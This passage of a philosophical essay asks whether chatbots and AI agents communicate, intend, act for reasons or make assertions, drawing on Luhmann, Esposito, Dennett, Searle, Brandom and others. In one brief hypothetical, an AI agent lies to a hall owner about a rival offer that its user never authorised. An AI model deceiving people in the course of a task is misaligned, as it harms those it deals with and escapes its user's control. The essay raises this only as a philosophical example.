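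In 2011 Baecker thought that computers were probably not yet taking part in communication. By 2016, as Harth and Lorenz note, he was writing that the concept of a social system could include communication with computers.

### Esposito and the contingency of other users

Esposito instead asked what happens when people communicate with something that does not think. Suppose someone waves away a fly and an onlooker takes it for a goodbye. On Luhmann's definition they have communicated, since the onlooker attributes an utterance to the other person and may respond to it. The person waving was at least thinking about something, but Esposito holds that an algorithm does not think at all, so she needed to explain how it differs from a watch. People learn the time from a watch, but they do not get angry with it for being late or wonder what it intends. A communication partner has to react to its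 user and produce information that neither of them had before.

Esposito's precedent was Luhmann's card index, with which he claimed to communicate. He had built up its cross-references over decades, and a query could lead him to combinations he had never written down. Robotic toys surprise children in a simpler way, because the toy reacts to what the child does and the child reads meaning into its reactions. Esposito calls this "virtual contingency" and compares it to a mirror, in which people see themselves from a new angle but do not meet anybody else.

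Algorithms on the web make use of other people's choices. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, originally ranked a page by the links that pointed to it and ignored the page's content. A link counted for more if it came from a page that itself had many important links. The search results therefore depended on many people who knew nothing of the searcher's question. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency". The user faces a perspective that is not her own and could have been different, but it comes from other users, not from the machine. The result is "artificial communication", in which the user communicates with an algorithm built for the purpose without communicating with its builder.

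Her account fits the advice about the car loan, since the chatbot's answer draws on what many people have written about debt and savings, though none of them was writing to this woman. It fits Esposito's example of AlphaGo less well. In 2016 the program made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that observers said no human would have thought of. Esposito holds that no algorithm can generate possibilities that are not implicit in its data. But AlphaGo had refined its play in millions of games against itself, so the surprise did not come only from other players. Developers also train language models by rewarding good answers, and some of the surprise in a chatbot's reply may come from that training and not from the people whose texts it learned from.

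Esposito extended the idea in a later book, *Artificial Communication*. It inspired Benedikt Zönnchen to place generative AI systems on a spectrum from tool to communication partner, rather than classify them as one or the other. An agent that negotiates with strangers could then be placed closer to the partner end than a program that completes sentences.

### Does the machine communicate or replace communication?

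Esposito seems to contradict herself. Höntsch points out in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* that Esposito says the algorithm can communicate, but also that it only follows programs and does not communicate with its user. Esposito's answer is that communication is complete when the recipient understands, so a user can communicate with a machine that does not think or communicate back.

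This removes the contradiction, but Höntsch objects that it turns an exception into the rule. Luhmann treated the misread wave as a marginal case and assumed double contingency between two parties that can both refer to themselves. Höntsch argues that computers provide information but can neither utter nor understand anything, so Esposito is describing another way of processing information that replaces communication. He adds that once a network has mixed the data of countless users, nobody can say whose utterance an output is, and without such an address people cannot follow it up. Luhmann once asked who communicates with whom when people pick items out of a computer system and recombine them, and admitted he had no answer.

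The argument from the missing address works better against databases than against chatbots, because a chatbot has a name and keeps a record of what it wrote, and its user can ask it to explain. But the address may not last. If the company replaces the model behind the name overnight, the woman with the loan will be asking "Why?" of a system that never gave the advice.

Harth and Lorenz criticise Esposito from the opposite side. Luhmann claimed to have freed the theory of communication from its dependence on human beings, yet in an earlier essay Esposito still required that somebody eventually understand the computer's output. Harth and Lorenz think it is enough for communication to continue. On their view, a shopper has understood Amazon's recommendation of a book by the time she presses the order button. This standard is too weak, because she may have responded only to the information, as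 she would to a price tag on a shelf. If she asks why Amazon thinks she would like the book, she is treating the recommendation as an utterance.

### Systems theory and language models

The fullest application of Luhmann's theory to language models is *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025). They ask whether a model can perform re-entry, Luhmann's term for a system applying the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations. A person does this when she asks whether something is really dangerous or whether she is just nervous. To do the same, a language model would have to treat its way of producing text as something that could be different, and change it accordingly.

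Zönnchen and colleagues doubt that any present model does so. They accept that a chain of thought shows a rudimentary kind of self-reference when it contains the question "Is this step correct?" and the answer alters the steps that follow. But they think the question appears only because it is a plausible continuation, and that a model can refer to its own words only if it receives them back as input. Neither point is decisive, because a plausible continuation can still help to control what comes next, and software feeds a model's words back to it at every step. Zönnchen and colleagues do not rule out re-entry in principle, and they hold that language models can serve as communication partners without it.

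Other recent work largely follows Esposito. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that systems like ChatGPT succeed by producing outputs from which people create their own information, not by resembling human intelligence. Nieto (2025) welcomes this as an alternative to treating language models as autonomous minds cut off from human practices. *Exploring Generative AI-User Interactions through Self-Programming and Structural Coupling* (Kim, 2025) describes how users and generative AI interact using Luhmann's concept of structural coupling, a lasting link between systems that influence each other while each keeps working in its own way.

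Roth and Lien (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini discuss poems written in computer code, with a user moderating, and asked whether an exchange with a machine at both ends could count as communication. A later version, *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026), describes the exchange as an illustration and asks, more cautiously, when such interactions are "communicatively consequential", particularly for organisations that let programs prepare their decisions. Because a person moderated, the exchange cannot show whether programs could keep communication going alone. Agents that write to each other unsupervised would be a better case. On Esposito's account, their messages would presumably become communication only once a person read them, while Harth and Lorenz could count them as communication as soon as one message took up another as an utterance.

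### Motives that hearers attribute

None of these positions can establish whether a speaker has the motives that a hearer attributes to it. Luhmann designed his theory so that communication would succeed either way. Two chatbots might give the woman with the loan the same advice and explanation. One gave the advice partly because of the risk of expensive borrowing, while the other made up the explanation afterwards. If she responds to both the same way, the communication is the same, although only the first chatbot told her why it gave the advice.

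Esposito says it makes no sense to ask what an algorithm intends, because it intends nothing. She bases this on her view of how algorithms work, not on Luhmann's concept of communication, which doesn't cover what goes on inside a participant. In 2017 she had search engines, voice assistants and game-playing programs in mind. Someone who thinks an AI agent forms and follows plans could accept everything Luhmann said about communication and still disagree with her about intentions.

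## Whether a machine can have intentions of its own

Esposito's denial that algorithms intend anything rests on a view of how machines work that philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed. Most current positions are older ones applied to new machines. The basic disagreement is over whether behaving as though it had beliefs and goals is enough for a machine to have them.

### The chess computer and the thermostat

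Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. You can take the physical stance and work from the voltages in its circuits, but this would take far too long. You can take the design stance and rely on what its parts are for, as when you expect the "undo" button to take back a move. An opponent at the board has to take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent and expecting it to play the best move they can find for it.

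Dennett went on to claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range of situations, the system is an intentional system.
2. Having beliefs, desires and intentions is nothing more than being such a system.
3. The stance works in this way on some machines.
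4. Those machines therefore have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Critics of Dennett's view reply that it makes thermostats believers, since you can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepted that the thermostat is a believer of the simplest kind and denied that a sharp line separates it from more complex ones. He also denied that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. He argued that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss real patterns, such as that people who promise to meet at six tend to turn up at six, whatever route they take.

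List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but rejects his second premise. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He would call a system an agent only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. This excludes the thermostat, which a simple mechanical description explains just as well. List thinks it also excludes the chess computer, because a rule that takes each position to the next explains its play without mentioning choice. This second exclusion is doubtful because, as List concedes in a note, someone who needs the program's objective function to state that rule may still be explaining its play by a goal.

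Millière and Buckner discuss a harder case for Dennett, a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. "Blockhead" holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. We could use the intentional stance to predict Blockhead as well as we predict any good talker, even though it only looks up its replies. Language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. But if Blockhead would have no beliefs, then having beliefs takes more than good conversation, and it matters how a machine arrives at its replies. This holds even though, as a defender of Dennett can point out, nobody could ever build the table.

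### Searle's Chinese room

Searle thought that no program could be enough to give a machine intentions of its own, however it arrived at its replies. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People push slips of Chinese writing under the door. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and pushes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word.

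Searle argued that running a program is not enough for thought, because thoughts have meaning and a program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their form. The man follows such rules perfectly without knowing what any symbol means, so following them is not enough for meaning. By the same reasoning, running a program would not be enough for intentions. If the man sends out the Chinese for "I intend to visit Shanghai", its readers understand that the message is about Shanghai but he does not, and on Searle's view there is nobody else in the room who could.

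According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and slips may understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as a woman understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that any understanding inside the man must be his own. A defender of the systems reply can deny this. If you ask the man in Chinese what his favourite dish is, the answer may differ from the one he gives in English, which suggests that the memorised system has something like views of its own. Searle found the idea of a second mind in the man's head absurd.

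Intuitions about the man in Searle's Chinese room may also be a poor guide to a system as large as a language model. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) worked out how long a person would need to do the model's arithmetic by hand. Summarising an essay with GPT-3, an early large model with 175 billion parameters, involves some 2,000 tokens and so about 2,000 × 175 billion = 350 trillion operations. At ten seconds each and forty hours a week, that takes around 500 million years. The calculation weakens the appeal to what seems obvious about a man with a rulebook, though it does not show that such a system understands anything.

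Searle accepted that a machine can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, and he left it to science to find out what those powers are. His argument therefore cannot be used to tell whether another kind of hardware has them.

It also leaves an AI system's words and internal states with only derived intentionality, which means that they get their aboutness from something else. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this and distinguish further steps of derivation. A model's aboutness derives from the people who wrote its training texts, whose own words have only derived aboutness, and a model that writes a chain of thought and continues from it adds another step. A shopping list also has only derived aboutness, but it still determines what someone buys once a person reads it. An AI agent writes the list, reads it and places the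 order itself. Anyone who says that the agent still intends nothing has to explain what a human reader adds.

### Keshet on sampling, and List on free will

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, tries to say what is missing. He argues for a conclusion about moral responsibility, but the argument turns on intention:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
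2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality (his term for the original kind) and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet contrasts a person who thinks she sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely faulty, because the reading means nothing to it. Similarly, someone who intends to keep a promise can recognise later that she has failed to keep it. Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer, even when it argues about ethics. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in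 another produce an excuse for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

His title refers to the last step in producing a token. The network gives each possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities, commonly with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where pᵢ is the probability of token i, zᵢ is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a chatbot has to advise the woman with the loan, and only two tokens are possible, "keep" with a score of 2 and "repay" with a score of 1. "Keep" then has a probability of about 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and about 88 per cent at 0.5. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Keshet says the draw varies the output without making the system its author.

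He is right about the draw, but this adds little to the case against machine agency. An operator can remove the draw by always taking the highest-scoring token, and nobody thinks that this alone would make the model an author. If the system weighs anything, it does so when it computes the scores. The draw does affect when the advice is settled, because if it decides between "keep" and "repay", nothing had settled the advice beforehand. But a man who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants can still intend to go to the one the coin picks, provided the result then guides what he does. So one would have to check whether the drawn token controls the rest of the advice.

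The fourth premise is the weak one. Keshet supports it mainly by describing how the models work. He says they learn statistical regularities, train on correct preceding text and not on their own output, and use sampling only when people run them. This describes pretraining, but in later stages, as Barandiaran and Almendros explain, developers have the model write its own chains of reasoning and reward the good ones, so it also learns from its own output. Even if his account of training were accurate, inferring from it what the network cannot do would commit what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

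Keshet answers that a system's functional organisation, however complex, does not make its states meaningful to the system itself. This protects the premise, but he names no observation that would distinguish a system whose states have meaning for it from one that merely functions as if they did. People have no doubt that their own states have meaning for them, and they assume the same of other human beings, but it is unclear on what grounds anyone could assume or deny it of a machine.

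List reaches nearly the opposite view of free will because he sets weaker conditions for it. On his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. He takes the third condition from the philosophy of mental causation, where it amounts to two tests. My intention to vote "yes" causes my arm to go up if I would not have raised it without the intention, and if I would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Precise states of my neurons usually fail the first test, because a slightly different pattern of firing would also have raised my arm.

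We can ask the same about the chatbot's advice. Suppose a state of the network represents the risk of expensive borrowing. If the advice changes when that state is absent, and stays the same when the state is present but the wording differs, then the state controls the advice in List's sense. For List, it would not matter that the program is deterministic. The machine's exact state may allow only one next step, while a description of what the system believes and wants leaves several open, and List thinks choice belongs to this coarser level. He adds that a free choice can be predictable, as when his friends know he will choose a non-alcoholic drink.

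One could object that List's criterion makes agency depend on our ignorance. He says that a system may count as a choosing agent if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. With better tools for inspecting networks, a system might then stop counting as an agent even though nothing about it had changed. His point about control partly answers this objection, because states that are too detailed to control an action remain too detailed however well engineers understand them. But this reply helps only if a network contains coarser states that pass the two tests.

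List and Keshet are closer on responsibility than the titles of their papers suggest. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He could therefore agree with Keshet that no one should blame today's models and still think that some of them make choices.

### States that do the work of belief and desire

On a middle position, a system needs stable internal states that function as beliefs and desires. Successful prediction of its behavior is not enough, but the states need not mean anything to the system itself. Beliefs represent how things are and desires how they are to be, and together they have to guide what the system does across many situations. An intention would also have to commit the system to a course of action and keep its later steps consistent with it.

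List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann for the claim that language models could well have beliefs in this sense. Many tasks, such as finding a way from Prague to Toronto, are hard to do well without accurate beliefs, which pushes people to form them. Predicting text may push language models in a similar way. A network that tracks who is where in a story will predict the next sentence better than one that doesn't, even though nobody trained it to have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann call whether a given model has such states "largely an empirical matter".

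Simon Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach to ChatGPT in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They conclude that language models have robust internal representations by the standards of several philosophical theories of representation. They leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act, which desires and intentions would require. Having representations doesn't settle that question, because a network could contain an excellent map of a city without having any desire to go anywhere in it.

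The obvious objection to this position is that chatbots are inconsistent. A chatbot may agree when the woman with the loan asks whether she should "keep a safety cushion", and agree again when she asks whether she should "stop wasting money on interest". A state that changes with every rewording cannot function as a belief. People's answers to polls also shift with the wording, so a few reversals do not prove that a system has no beliefs about the matter. But its advice has to stay the same under most rewordings before it makes sense to credit the chatbot with a view. Consistency is a matter of degree, and one model may well have views on some topics but not on others.

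### From plain observations to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think we can find out whether a chatbot has beliefs and plans without examining its internal workings. People learn about each other's beliefs and plans by talking, without inspecting neurons, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat chatbots differently. They start from what any user can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user says that Gareth Evans wrote it, it admits the mistake and corrects it.

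They then add links between mental capacities. A being that reliably answers questions knows things, and therefore believes them. Answering is a speech act and therefore an action. Actions have intentions that set their goals, and a being that selects actions to reach its goals can reason. From the first observation, they thus arrive at the Whole Hog Thesis: ChatGPT is a full cognitive and linguistic agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They rely on an action being strong evidence of an intention, which only strong contrary evidence could outweigh, and do not claim that the links hold necessarily.

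Much of their case replies to bad arguments on the other side. The fact that a chatbot completes text doesn't show that this is all it does, just as the fact that Michael Jordan was a basketball player doesn't show that he was nothing else. It doesn't help the sceptic to add that text completion explains everything the chatbot does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the chatbot understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. Silly mistakes don't show that a chatbot has no mind either, since small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

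The argument works only if "answers" has the same sense in every premise, and the word can be used in two senses. In a thin sense, a ticket machine answers when someone asks it for the fare to Leeds. Anyone can observe that a chatbot does this and much more, but answering in this sense is no evidence of an intention. In a fuller sense, someone who answers means to tell the other person something. Answering in this sense does involve an intention, but casual observation is not enough to establish that a chatbot does it.

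Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that people speak literally, rather than loosely or in pretence, when they say that ChatGPT answers them. They may be right, but what users literally say can still be false. We can safely infer intentions from a human being's answers because a fluent human reply rarely has any other source. A language model is trained on an enormous number of replies by people who had intentions, which gives a second explanation of why its own replies look intended. This does not refute the Whole Hog Thesis, but it does make the observations weaker evidence of intentions in chatbots than in people. Examining the network's internal states is one way to decide between the two explanations, but Cappelen and Dever say that their view does not depend on those details.

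### Four theories of agency

The positions so far mostly concern beliefs and goals in general. Theories of agency are more specific about what a being must do with its beliefs and goals to count as an agent. Four of these theories are useful to compare because they lead to different conclusions.

Besides requiring that intentions fit together, Bratman's theory of planning holds that plans are usually partial and resist reconsideration. A woman who has decided to visit her brother in June still has to choose between the train and the car. Her plan raises that question and rules out a conference in the same week. She also does not rethink the visit from the beginning each time she thinks of June. An AI agent that keeps a task list may do all of this. If it is organising a reunion and has booked a hall for Saturday, it should look for caterers who are free on Saturday and ignore those who are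 not.

Someone may object that the list is only a file. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison can support either side. Leonard plainly has intentions, although he stores many of them on paper. But even without his notes, he would still want to find his wife's killer, and it is unclear what an AI agent would want if someone erased its files.

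Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that Patrick Butlin focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. Such a system is trained to maximise its total reward rather than its immediate reward, so it learns to take steps that bring rewards only later. Some systems also learn a model of their surroundings. They can estimate an action's value by adding up the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability: Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where s is the present situation, a the action and s′ a situation that may follow. Butlin argues that such a system acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them.

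Dung thinks this is too quick. The brain also runs calculations about movement that a person can't notice or reflect on, and nobody calls those the person's reasons. In his view, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, can consider its reasons as reasons, and can endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to act for reasons.

Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five scales, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy (starting and learning without someone else's intervention), efficacy (affecting the world without a go-between) and planning. A chess engine has goals, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only the eyes, is low on efficacy and high on everything else. Dung does not assume that one can always say which of two systems is "more" of an agent, but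 he holds that a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. The scheme describes differences well, but except on the scale for acting for reasons, it does not specify how high a system must score before it has intentions of its own.

Barandiaran and Almendros set conditions for agency that no present language model meets. They draw on theories that ground the mind in living bodies, and their main example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium produces its own membrane and chemistry, and so separates itself from its surroundings (individuality). Because it can die, some things are good for it and others bad (normativity). It is also the source of its own movement towards what is good for it (interactional asymmetry). A hospital patient who benefits from a nurse's care meets the normativity condition but does not act, because the nurse is the source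 of the care.

ChatGPT fails the first condition because other people build and maintain it. It fails the second because its goals come from its developers and nothing is at stake for it. Barandiaran and Almendros think a model can come closer to meeting the third. A chatbot only reacts to prompts, but memory, planning and tools let a model change some of what it reacts to next, so more of its behaviour originates in the system. They still call the result automatic rather than autonomous.

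Dung would object that a theory of agency should not depend on how a being came about or what it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that theirs does not. They allow norms to arise from a person's habits and sense of identity as well as from metabolism, and an artificial system that really sustained itself would presumably qualify. A more serious doubt is whether a being needs norms that arise in these ways to have intentions. The woman who means to repay her loan in March got the date from her bank, and an employee gets most of his goals from an employer. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that these goals are part of lives in which something matters to the person, and that an AI agent's task is not part of any such life. If so, they have explained why an agent does not care about the reunion, but it could still settle on Saturday as part of a plan.

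The table applies the four theories to three cases. The agent is the one that organises the reunion.

| Theory | Thermostat | Chatbot | AI agent with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman: plans that guide later steps and exclude rivals | No. It only compares two temperatures. | Within one conversation, if an outline it has produced constrains what follows. | Often, if its task list persists and it keeps to it. |
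| Butlin: learning from interaction which steps serve a goal | No. Its designers fixed its responses. | Arguable. Pretraining is not enough, but rewards for working through a problem may be. | Yes, if it learned from rewards on tasks with many steps. Adding tools alone is not enough. |
| Dung: five scales | At most a trace of goal-directedness, with a little efficacy. | Some goal-directedness and planning, little autonomy or efficacy. Acting for reasons is open. | Higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning. Acting for reasons is still open. |
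| Barandiaran and Almendros: individuality, normativity, asymmetry | No. It does not sustain itself or set its own norms. | No. It fails the first two conditions and mostly reacts to prompts. | No, though it is more often the source of what it does. |

Memory and tools hardly matter under the fourth theory, but they do matter under the first three, so under those three a conclusion about chatbots from a few years ago does not carry over to agents.

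### Weights, instance or character

Someone who grants that an AI system has an intention still has to say which part of the system has it. When the reunion agent "intends" to book the hall, the candidates include the computer, the network's weights (the numbers learned in training), the running process that uses them, and the character in whose name the messages are sent.

List rules out the computer itself as the thing that could have intentions. He thinks that a person has free will and the brain does not, although the brain makes it possible, and that an AI system likewise differs from the device that runs it. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system would be if it is not the device. They point to the text, which the network turns into arrays of numbers, the blocks of operations that transform those arrays, and the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it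 is processing.

The same weights can serve thousands of users at once, which makes it hard to attribute intentions to them, even though people say that "Claude" or "ChatGPT" did something. Suppose that the agent asks the hall's owner for a lower price, and the owner's agent, which runs on the same model, tries to keep the price up. If the weights had both intentions, they would intend two things that cannot both happen, which would violate Bratman's demand. It is more sensible to say that the weights give rise to two agents, or to none. The weights could still have general dispositions, such as a tendency to be polite, which show up in every conversation.

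That leaves something tied to the particular task or conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers distinguishes the model from the instances that run it and from the thread of a single conversation. A thread is suited to holding an intention because it contains the text that connects an earlier decision with later steps. But a user can edit an earlier message, which splits one thread into two with a common past, and an operator can move the thread to another model halfway through. If the reunion agent continues on a new model with the old task list, it may carry out the plan faithfully, but this raises a question human beings never face, which is whether it is acting on its own intention or an inherited one.

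Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that users are dealing with a character. The model plays a helpful assistant, as it could play a pirate, and people may describe the character as wanting things without supposing that the model wants them. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot may say that it has done so, but if you regenerate its final answer, it can name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it had not settled on a single object when it said it had.

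The example is good evidence against an intention in that game, but it doesn't generalise easily. The reunion agent's booking for Saturday is in its file, and regenerating the next message will not move it to Sunday. The comparison with acting is also imperfect. An actor who plays a murderer has other intentions, such as getting through the scene, but the role-play view does not claim that a second speaker behind the assistant is only pretending. Further training can also make the assistant's character so steady that it appears in almost every conversation, and then saying that the system "is only playing the assistant" is less informative than it seems. An email sent in character still reaches its recipient, and Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warn that role play can do real harm when the system has access to tools.

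van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes a larger bearer. A chatbot writes nothing until someone prompts it, and someone has to judge the result, so she regards user and model as a single collaborative agent. The model is the part that is neither autonomous nor independent, and the user supervises. This suits a man who drafts a letter with a chatbot and corrects it line by line. He supplies the intention, and the letter is his.

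It fits the reunion agent less well. Having to wait for a request does not rule out intentions, since a shop assistant who speaks only when customers ask her something still means what she says. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not gone. More importantly, an agent may take steps that its user neither ordered nor foresaw. If it falsely tells the hall's owner that a rival has offered a better price, the user did not intend the lie, though he may still be held responsible for it. If anything intended the owner to believe in a rival offer, it was neither the user nor van Lier's partnership, unless a partnership can intend what its only supervising member would have forbidden.

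## Giving reasons and standing by what one says

Suppose the reunion agent asks the hall's owner for a lower price, and the owner asks why he should agree. The agent truthfully replies that most of the guests are pensioners on small incomes. That is a fair reason for a discount, but it may not be why the agent asked. Perhaps the agent haggles over every price, whoever the guests are.

Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man who needs exercise may know that walking to his neighbour's house will do him good, but go only because he wants to see her. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held at the time that a reason makes an act intelligible without causing it. Davidson replied that they could not explain the "because" in "He went because he wanted to see her."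 He argued that the reason someone acts on consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that together these cause the act.

Davidson later saw that a desire and a belief can cause an act without being the person's reason for it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but he did not drop him for that reason, or even intentionally. A desire and a belief have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

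The same difficulty arises with the agent. If the word "pensioners" in its instructions makes it more likely to ask for a discount, it may be treating the guests' small incomes as a reason to ask, or it may be asking only because "pensioners" and "discount" often occur together in its training text. One could test this by telling the agent that these pensioners are rich and seeing whether it still asks.

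### Sellars and the space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing what he says in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing a state inside him. In this space, people justify their claims and ask others to justify theirs. In Sellars's example, John sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric light. He calls a tie green, but when a friend takes it out into the daylight, they see that it is blue. John learns to say indoors that a tie "looks green", which lets him report his impression without vouching for the colour. Sellars concluded that even a simple colour report depends on knowing in what conditions such reports are reliable.

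A speaker could meet Sellars's standard for giving a reason without meeting Davidson's, which requires that the reason caused the action. The agent's remark about pensioners belongs in the space of reasons if the agent can back it up and draw consequences from it, even if the guests' incomes had nothing to do with why it asked. The hall's owner can test whether the agent can do this by talking to it, but he can't learn from conversation alone what caused the request.

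### Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a detailed account of assertion, above all in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what everyone has claimed and what they are entitled to claim. A player who asserts something commits herself to the claim and whatever follows from it, licenses others to repeat it and rely on it, and takes on the responsibility of showing that she is entitled to it if challenged.

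Speakers are usually entitled to their claims by default. Nobody asks for proof that there have been black dogs, for example. When someone properly challenges a claim, the speaker can give a reason, point to her reliability as an observer, or refer the challenger to the person who told her. If none of these works, she should withdraw the claim. Withdrawing it ends her commitment, and those who relied on her word must find other support or give the claim up too. A speaker who often makes claims she can't defend loses authority, and others stop treating her word as entitling them to believe what she says.

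We can train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it may be as reliable as any person. Brandom denies that the parrot asserts anything, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green", and it can't use "That's red" as a reason or respond to a challenge. *The Space of Reasons*, a blog post by sotto voce, makes the similar point that a recording of somebody saying that the door is locked asserts nothing, even if the door is locked.

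Unlike the parrot, a chatbot will say that red things are coloured and that a pillar box can't be red and green all over. Many chatbots now accept photographs too, so one can no longer object that they have never encountered anything red. The parrot is therefore a poor comparison for them. If they fail to assert anything, it is more likely because they can't take on the responsibility that goes with a claim. For Brandom, that responsibility also depends on other people. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, quotes his view that commitments are social statuses, which exist because the members of a community treat one another as committed.

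### Is this mushroom edible?

Suppose a forager sends a chatbot a photograph of a white mushroom with a ring round its stem, and it replies that this is an edible field mushroom. An expert who said so would be committed to what follows from it, such as that the gills are pink or brown and that the mushroom will not poison anyone. The expert would also entitle the forager to fry it and to tell her husband it is safe. The chatbot draws the same connections when she asks, and she may well rely on its word as she would on the expert's. The only doubt is whether the chatbot has made itself responsible for anything.

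She turns the mushroom over and writes that the gills are white. This is a good challenge, because ripe field mushrooms do not have white gills and she can see the gills for herself. The chatbot replies that young field mushrooms have pale gills and that the cap and ring fit. This reply also counts as a move in Brandom's game, since she can weigh it and look for evidence against it.

Davidson would ask whether the cap and ring led the chatbot to its answer. It may have matched the whole photograph to pictures of field mushrooms and put the defence together afterwards. Brandom's game allows this, just as mathematicians may guess a theorem first and prove it later. But it matters to the forager, because a defence made up afterwards can help her judge this mushroom but is weak evidence of how well the chatbot recognises mushrooms in general. She could ask for a source instead, since people can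 answer a challenge by passing it on to whoever told them. Schlangen objects that a chatbot's statement about its source is just as unreliable as the original claim. This is right if the chatbot cites a field guide from memory, but less so if it links to a page she can read.

Then she digs up the base of the stem and finds it in a bag of white skin. The chatbot says that it was wrong, that white gills and a bag like this are signs of a destroying angel, which is deadly, and that she must not eat the mushroom. Anyone who withdraws a claim should also give up whatever depended on it, so if the chatbot had suggested a recipe, it should withdraw that too. It can do this within the conversation. But another forager may send the same photograph an hour later and get the original answer, and we would not say that an expert had withdrawn a claim if he kept repeating it to other people.

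Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list what people expect of someone who makes an assertion: that she will defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it true, not contradict it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. They find that advanced chatbots do all this "to an impressive degree", though far from perfectly. The mushroom exchange supports their finding, at least within a single conversation, though a chatbot that gave way to every objection would have responded the same way.

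### Nothing to lose

If the forager had eaten the mushroom on an expert's advice, he would have lost her trust and perhaps his job. It is hard to see what the chatbot would have lost. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, build an argument on this difference. They hold that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model straight from pretraining fails the first test because its outputs only have to be probable. Training for correctness may give a model outputs with a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that it still fails the second. Their argument about sanctions runs roughly as follows:

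1. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and only a being that others can sanction for breaking them can take part.
2. Others can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility is not bad for present language models, because they have no interests.
4. So present language models cannot assert anything.

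Butlin and Viebahn grant that people can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this tracking because they are trained on human ratings of their answers.

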